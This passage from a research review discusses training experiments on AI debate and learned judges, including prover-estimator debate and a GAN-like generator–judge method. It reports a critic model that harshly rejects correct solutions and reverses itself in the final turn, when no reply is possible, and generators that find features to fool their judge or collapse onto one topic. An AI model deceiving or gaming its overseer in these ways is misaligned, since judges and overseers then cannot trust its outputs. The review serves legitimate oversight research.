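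Meanwhile, the critic learned to attack every solution harshly, even correct ones. In debates with four turns, it sometimes agreed with Alice at first and then called her solution wrong in its final turn, when she could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the judge's agreement with the truth dropped sharply, mostly because it rejected more correct solutions. The same thing happened more slowly with a stronger judge.

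Alice's training compares several attempts at the same problem, so only the differences in reward matter. This is why she could keep improving while the judge got worse. If the judge rejects 90% of correct solutions and 97% of wrong ones, a correct solution still earns more than three times as much reward on average as a wrong one. Alice stops learning only when Bob makes the judge reject both equally often, which may be close to what happened when he had no word limit.

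The experiment shows no sign of circling. The critic adopted one dishonest strategy and kept it, which suggests that the pair was moving towards a bad resting point, although Alice's answers were improving. The published curves come from a single random seed, and Kenton and colleagues argue that the problems were too easy for the debaters. Wells and colleagues limited each turn to 768 tokens, which gave Alice more room to improve.

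### A prover that barely moved

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train prover-estimator debate, in which the prover breaks a claim into subclaims and the estimator gives each one a probability. They used separate copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for the two players, and later tried models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The questions came from a reading-comprehension benchmark with long passages, and stronger models checked the final subclaims.

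The schedule made the prover the slow leader, in line with the theory. The estimator updated in every iteration and the prover in every fifth, so a run of 100 iterations gave the prover only about 20 updates. The estimator's training minimised the Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 or 0). The prover was rewarded for exposing the estimator's errors and for reaching correct answers, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model.

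Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and its Brier score fluctuated without steadily improving. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the original model barely changed. The larger models gave similarly noisy results. In a printed transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims are mostly unrelated to the claim they should support, and the estimator's probabilities are close to one half.

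Guan and Hou conclude that the failure comes from a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and gradient training, rather than from scale or implementation. The prover's KL divergence stayed flat, so it was still behaving much like the original model, and Guan and Hou themselves say that a frozen prover would probably have given comparable results. This doesn't fit their abstract's description of agents that converge to degenerate strategies, because the players would have had to change their behaviour to reach those strategies.

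The estimator's failure is even harder to attribute to the game. If the prover barely changes, the estimator is doing ordinary supervised learning on labelled examples of a nearly fixed kind. The small model, the noisy labels and the incoherent subclaims are more likely explanations for its failure to improve. Guan and Hou list most of these among their limitations, along with shallow debates and limited computing power. The 8-billion-parameter model took four days to train for 120 iterations.

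The experiment is therefore a case of stalling, and does not show whether prover-estimator debate can work. Guan and Hou suggest starting instead by training the estimator on carefully chosen subclaims until its probabilities are reliable, and only then training the prover. If the prover's behaviour then changed substantially and it won by misleading the estimator, that would be evidence of a mismatch.

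### When the judge learns too

Kenton et al. and Wells et al. both kept their judges frozen. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside a model that sets tasks and another that solves them, but it freezes the judge and the task-setter while the solver learns, and it doesn't involve a debate. The most informative evidence about a judge that learns comes from *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman et al., 2026), whose method resembles a GAN made of language models. A generator writes answers, and a judge learns to distinguish them from a collection of good reference answers. The generator's reward is the probability the judge assigns to its answer being a reference.

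A generator trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge reached 94.9% accuracy on four-digit multiplication, about the same as one trained on the true answers. The judge's accuracy fell close to 50%, as expected when it can no longer tell the two kinds of answer apart. A weak judge could also score 50%, but the generator's high accuracy suggests that the judge's score fell because the generator's answers had improved.

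Training was less stable on open-ended writing. When the generator wrote abstracts for scientific papers, its reward and the judge's accuracy rose and fell in a sawtooth pattern. Bou and colleagues suggest that the generator finds features that fool the judge, the judge learns to detect them, and the generator switches to others. Circling begins this way, but if the judge can still detect the old features, the generator has to find new ones and may get better each time.

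In their largest experiment, on abstracts for medical research grants, Bou and colleagues mixed past answers into the judge's training data to preserve its accuracy on them. The judge's accuracy on new answers kept falling and recovering, but its accuracy on old ones stayed high. The generator also improved on an outside test. When five other language models had to pick the generated abstract out of a pair, their error rate rose from at most 4% to about 35%. People with or studying for a doctorate in a biomedical field were wrong 55% of the time, up from 44% before the generator's training. These results suggest that training made real progress while oscillating, though Bou and colleagues acknowledge that it was still unstable.

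They also smoothed the rewards by scoring answers with a slowly updated average of the judge's weights. This may reduce noise, but it doesn't necessarily stop rotation. In the game $xy$, if one player responds to a lagging average of the other's position, the pair spirals outward even in continuous time, because the delay makes that player overshoot. Bou and colleagues introduced the averaging and the stored answers in the same experiment, so the results don't show how much either one helped.

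In the paper-abstract task, freezing the judge stopped the oscillation but led to a worse result. The generator was trained against a frozen Claude Haiku 4.5, which had to pick the real abstract from a pair. The reward rose steadily, but the generator settled on almost a single topic, and by the end 125 of 128 generated abstracts were about the effect of microplastics on Pacific oysters. With the trained judge, the abstracts stayed varied and on biomedical topics. The comparison isn't exact, because the two judges were different models and gave rewards in different ways.

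A debate judge can't learn in quite this way, because Bou and colleagues' judge needs good reference answers, and debate is meant for questions that may not have them. An engineer could train the judge on questions with known answers and then use it on others, but would have to check that the debaters hadn't found tricks that work only when nobody knows the answer.
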